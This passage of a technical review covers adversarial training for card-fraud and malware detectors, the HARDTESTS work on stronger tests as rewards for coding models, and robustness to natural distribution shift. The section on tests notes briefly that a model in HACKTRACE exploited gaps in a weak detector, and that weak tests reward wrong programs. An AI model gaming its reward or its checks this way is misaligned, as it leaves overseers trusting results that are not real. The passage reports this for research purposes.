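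Training on valid examples also took little time in this study. Each monthly update took 0.76 hours with MalGuise, compared with 0.71 to 1.08 hours with PGD. The MalGuise time was short because Li and colleagues attacked only the newest month's files and ran 30 searches in parallel. When they attacked the older files as well, the time rose to 18.4 hours and the detector missed far more ordinary malware.

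### Carrying an attack through to the bank's features

The closest evidence on card fraud comes from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) used about 34 million online card payments from a payment network, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The detector combined many decision trees and used about 250 expert-designed features, including counts and totals over a card's past payments.

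An attacker can't set those totals directly, so the training changes the fields that he controls and works out the consequences:

1. A search alters a fraud's amount, time, location, internet connection or card, within a limit on the total cost.
2. The system updates the features that depend on those fields. If a card's payments in the past hour total $1,200 and the search cuts the current payment from $100 to $50, the new total is $1,150.
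3. Changes in time are harder, because they alter which past payments count. For busy merchants, the system looks up the average value at the new hour. For cards with few payments, a separate model estimates it.
4. The detector trains on the altered frauds, and the process repeats until its performance under attack stops improving.

The estimates keep training fast but may not match any real history. For example, a model could estimate 4.3 payments in the past day. Melo and colleagues dropped the features they couldn't estimate well, after checking that this hardly affected the detector.

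The costs assigned to an attacker's changes, set after interviews with fraud experts, add up to 100 when every change is at its maximum. Changing the internet connection costs 3 and changing the location costs 4, while switching to a completely different stolen card costs 49. Under moderate attacks, adversarial training prevented a performance loss of about 30%. It made a much larger difference under the most aggressive attacks, where the ordinary detector did no better than guessing.

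Without any attack, the adversarially trained detectors scored 4% to 7% lower than the ordinary detector, or about 0.39 to 0.40 compared with 0.42. The score is the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate, counting only false-alarm rates up to 1%. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how often thieves adapt to the detector.

Protection also depended on which attacks the detector had trained on. A detector trained on attacks with a cost limit of 30, too low for an attacker to change the card, resisted small attacks better than detectors trained with higher limits. Training with limits of 65 and 82 gave similar protection, partly because both limits allow the same kinds of change.

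Melo and colleagues didn't compare their method with the simpler alternative of altering the totals directly, so their study doesn't show that carrying the attack through was necessary. They also tested only simulated attacks of the kind used in training, and they suggest testing the method on data in which fraudsters really did change their behaviour. In FraudBench, adversarial training was the network's best defence on the three data sets with rules, but those tests also used only simulated attacks of the kind used in training. Success on one data set doesn't guarantee success on another. In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues found that adversarial training alone didn't fully protect models on the phishing and intensive-care data.

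### Better tests as a better reward

Tests have a different role in training a coding model because they determine which programs are rewarded. A wrong program can be rewarded if the tests are weak, or a correct one penalized if they are invalid.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025) built HARDTESTGEN, a system that writes tests for contest problems, and used it to produce HARDTESTS, a collection of tests for 26,600 problems. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the problem. It also writes a program that draws random inputs within the stated limits, or, if the answers fall into categories such as "Yes" and "No", a separate program for each category. Finally, it describes plausible but flawed solutions and writes programs to generate inputs that would make them fail or run too slowly.

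A validator, also written by GPT-4o, removes inputs that break the problem's rules. The system then runs up to eight human-written solutions and accepts their outputs if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The cost averaged $0.23 per problem.

He and colleagues compared the tests' verdicts with those of official tests or the contest sites. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. The figures are averages over four difficulty levels for programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. TACO is an earlier collection of problems and tests.

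| Tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| HARDTESTS, directly written inputs only | 42.4% | 92.3% |
| With random and category-based inputs as well | 64.7% | 92.0% |
| With inputs aimed at flawed solutions as well | 79.2% | 91.7% |

Aiming inputs at likely mistakes added 14.5 points of precision and rejected hardly any more correct programs. The advantage depends on who wrote the programs. On human submissions, TACO's precision was slightly higher than that of HARDTESTS (81.5% against 79.1%), although its recall was much lower. He et al. attribute the difference to slow programs, which large inputs expose and which are more common among the models' mistakes than among people's. Even with the full tests, 44% of the 7B model's accepted programs on the hardest problems were wrong.

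To see how this affects training, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on the same roughly 5,000 problems, one with each set of tests. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. They then evaluated both models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems kept out of HARDTESTS.

| Training | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
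|---|---:|---:|
| None beyond the original model | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| With TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| With HARDTESTS | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Within ten attempts, the model trained on HARDTESTS solved 68 problems, compared with 60 for the model trained on TACO and 59 for the original model. On the first attempt, it solved the equivalent of about one more problem than the original. These gains are in the same direction as CodeHacker's training result for a model of the same size, but each difference is small enough that another run could change it.

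The same tests were less helpful when He and colleagues used them to select solutions for the model to imitate. Imitating its own accepted solutions lowered the model's first-attempt score from 38.5% to 36.0% but raised its ten-attempt score to 60.0%. Imitating rejected solutions lowered the first-attempt score more, to 34.0%, so selection still made some difference.

Better tests don't remove the incentive to take shortcuts. Any fixed set of tests may have gaps that a model can learn to exploit, as the model in HACKTRACE exploited gaps in a weak detector.

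### From artificial changes to natural ones

A model that resists artificial changes to its inputs might also handle natural changes better. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), the classic test of this idea, compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. These included artificial changes, such as blur, noise and PGD attacks, and unaltered photographs from new sources.

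More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so a high score there doesn't show that a special training method worked. Taori and colleagues therefore measured effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and β is the accuracy expected on the new photographs from ordinary models with the same standard score. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 68% on the new photographs, a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 70% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

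Effective robustness to artificial changes did not reliably predict effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and −0.05 for PGD attacks. Adversarial training helped with small differences between neighbouring video frames, by 6.7 and 4.9 points on two data sets. But adversarially trained models were less accurate to begin with, and on average they still did worse on the frames than comparable models without the training. Larger and more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, though not reliably. On ImageNetV2, the best model trained on such data reduced the drop in accuracy only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

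These results concern image models from 2020, but newer security studies suggest the same conclusion. Zaro's detectors caught over 90% of known network attacks after strong alterations, but far fewer attacks from hidden families. Li and colleagues tested detectors on malware that changed naturally over time, with 35% to 50% of the families in each test month absent the month before. Training on small PGD changes kept detection of the new month's unaltered malware within 8 points of the original detector's, while training on larger changes lowered it by 10 to 16 points. Neither result suggests that training on artificial changes prepared the detector for new malware.

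### Why an unseen merchant category stays uncovered

Suppose a bank's detector has a one-hot column u for a merchant category with no training payments. The column adds $w_u x_u$ to the score z, where $w_u$ is the weight the detector learns for that category. Training adjusts this weight according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_u} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_u$$

Every training payment has $x_u = 0$, so this expression is always zero. It is also zero for the altered payments if the search changes only amounts, times and cards. Even a million valid attacks in known categories would therefore provide no information about the new category's weight. A decision tree has the same problem, because it can't learn a split from a column that never varies. Melo and colleagues' attacks don't change the merchant, so their results don't cover this case.

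If the bank let the search move frauds into the new category, every training payment there would be fraudulent, because attacks of this kind start only from frauds. The detector would probably learn to flag the whole category, which few banks could accept. The bank would therefore also need examples of legitimate purchases. It could use some from a similar category, such as pharmacy purchases for a new kind of health shop, but how useful they were would depend on how similar the customers' habits turned out to be.

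Researchers who study malware and network attacks describe the same limitation. *Phantomware* (2026) argues that adversarial training mainly exposes a detector to specific ways of evading it, and criticises an earlier malware detector for being tested on the same attacks that supplied its training examples. *Phantomware* proposes a rival method that generates more varied synthetic malware, but the criticism is sound. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), adversarial training cut the average success rate of attacks on network-intrusion detectors from 56% to 25%, though results varied between attacks.

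Some protection could still carry over. If training on attacks in known categories makes the detector rely less on payment amounts and more on rapid sequences of payments, it may catch the same sequences in a new category. A bank can test this by holding out one category at a time and comparing the recall of normally and adversarially trained detectors on that category, at the same false-alarm rate. Each category has few frauds, so the bank would have to combine results across many categories.
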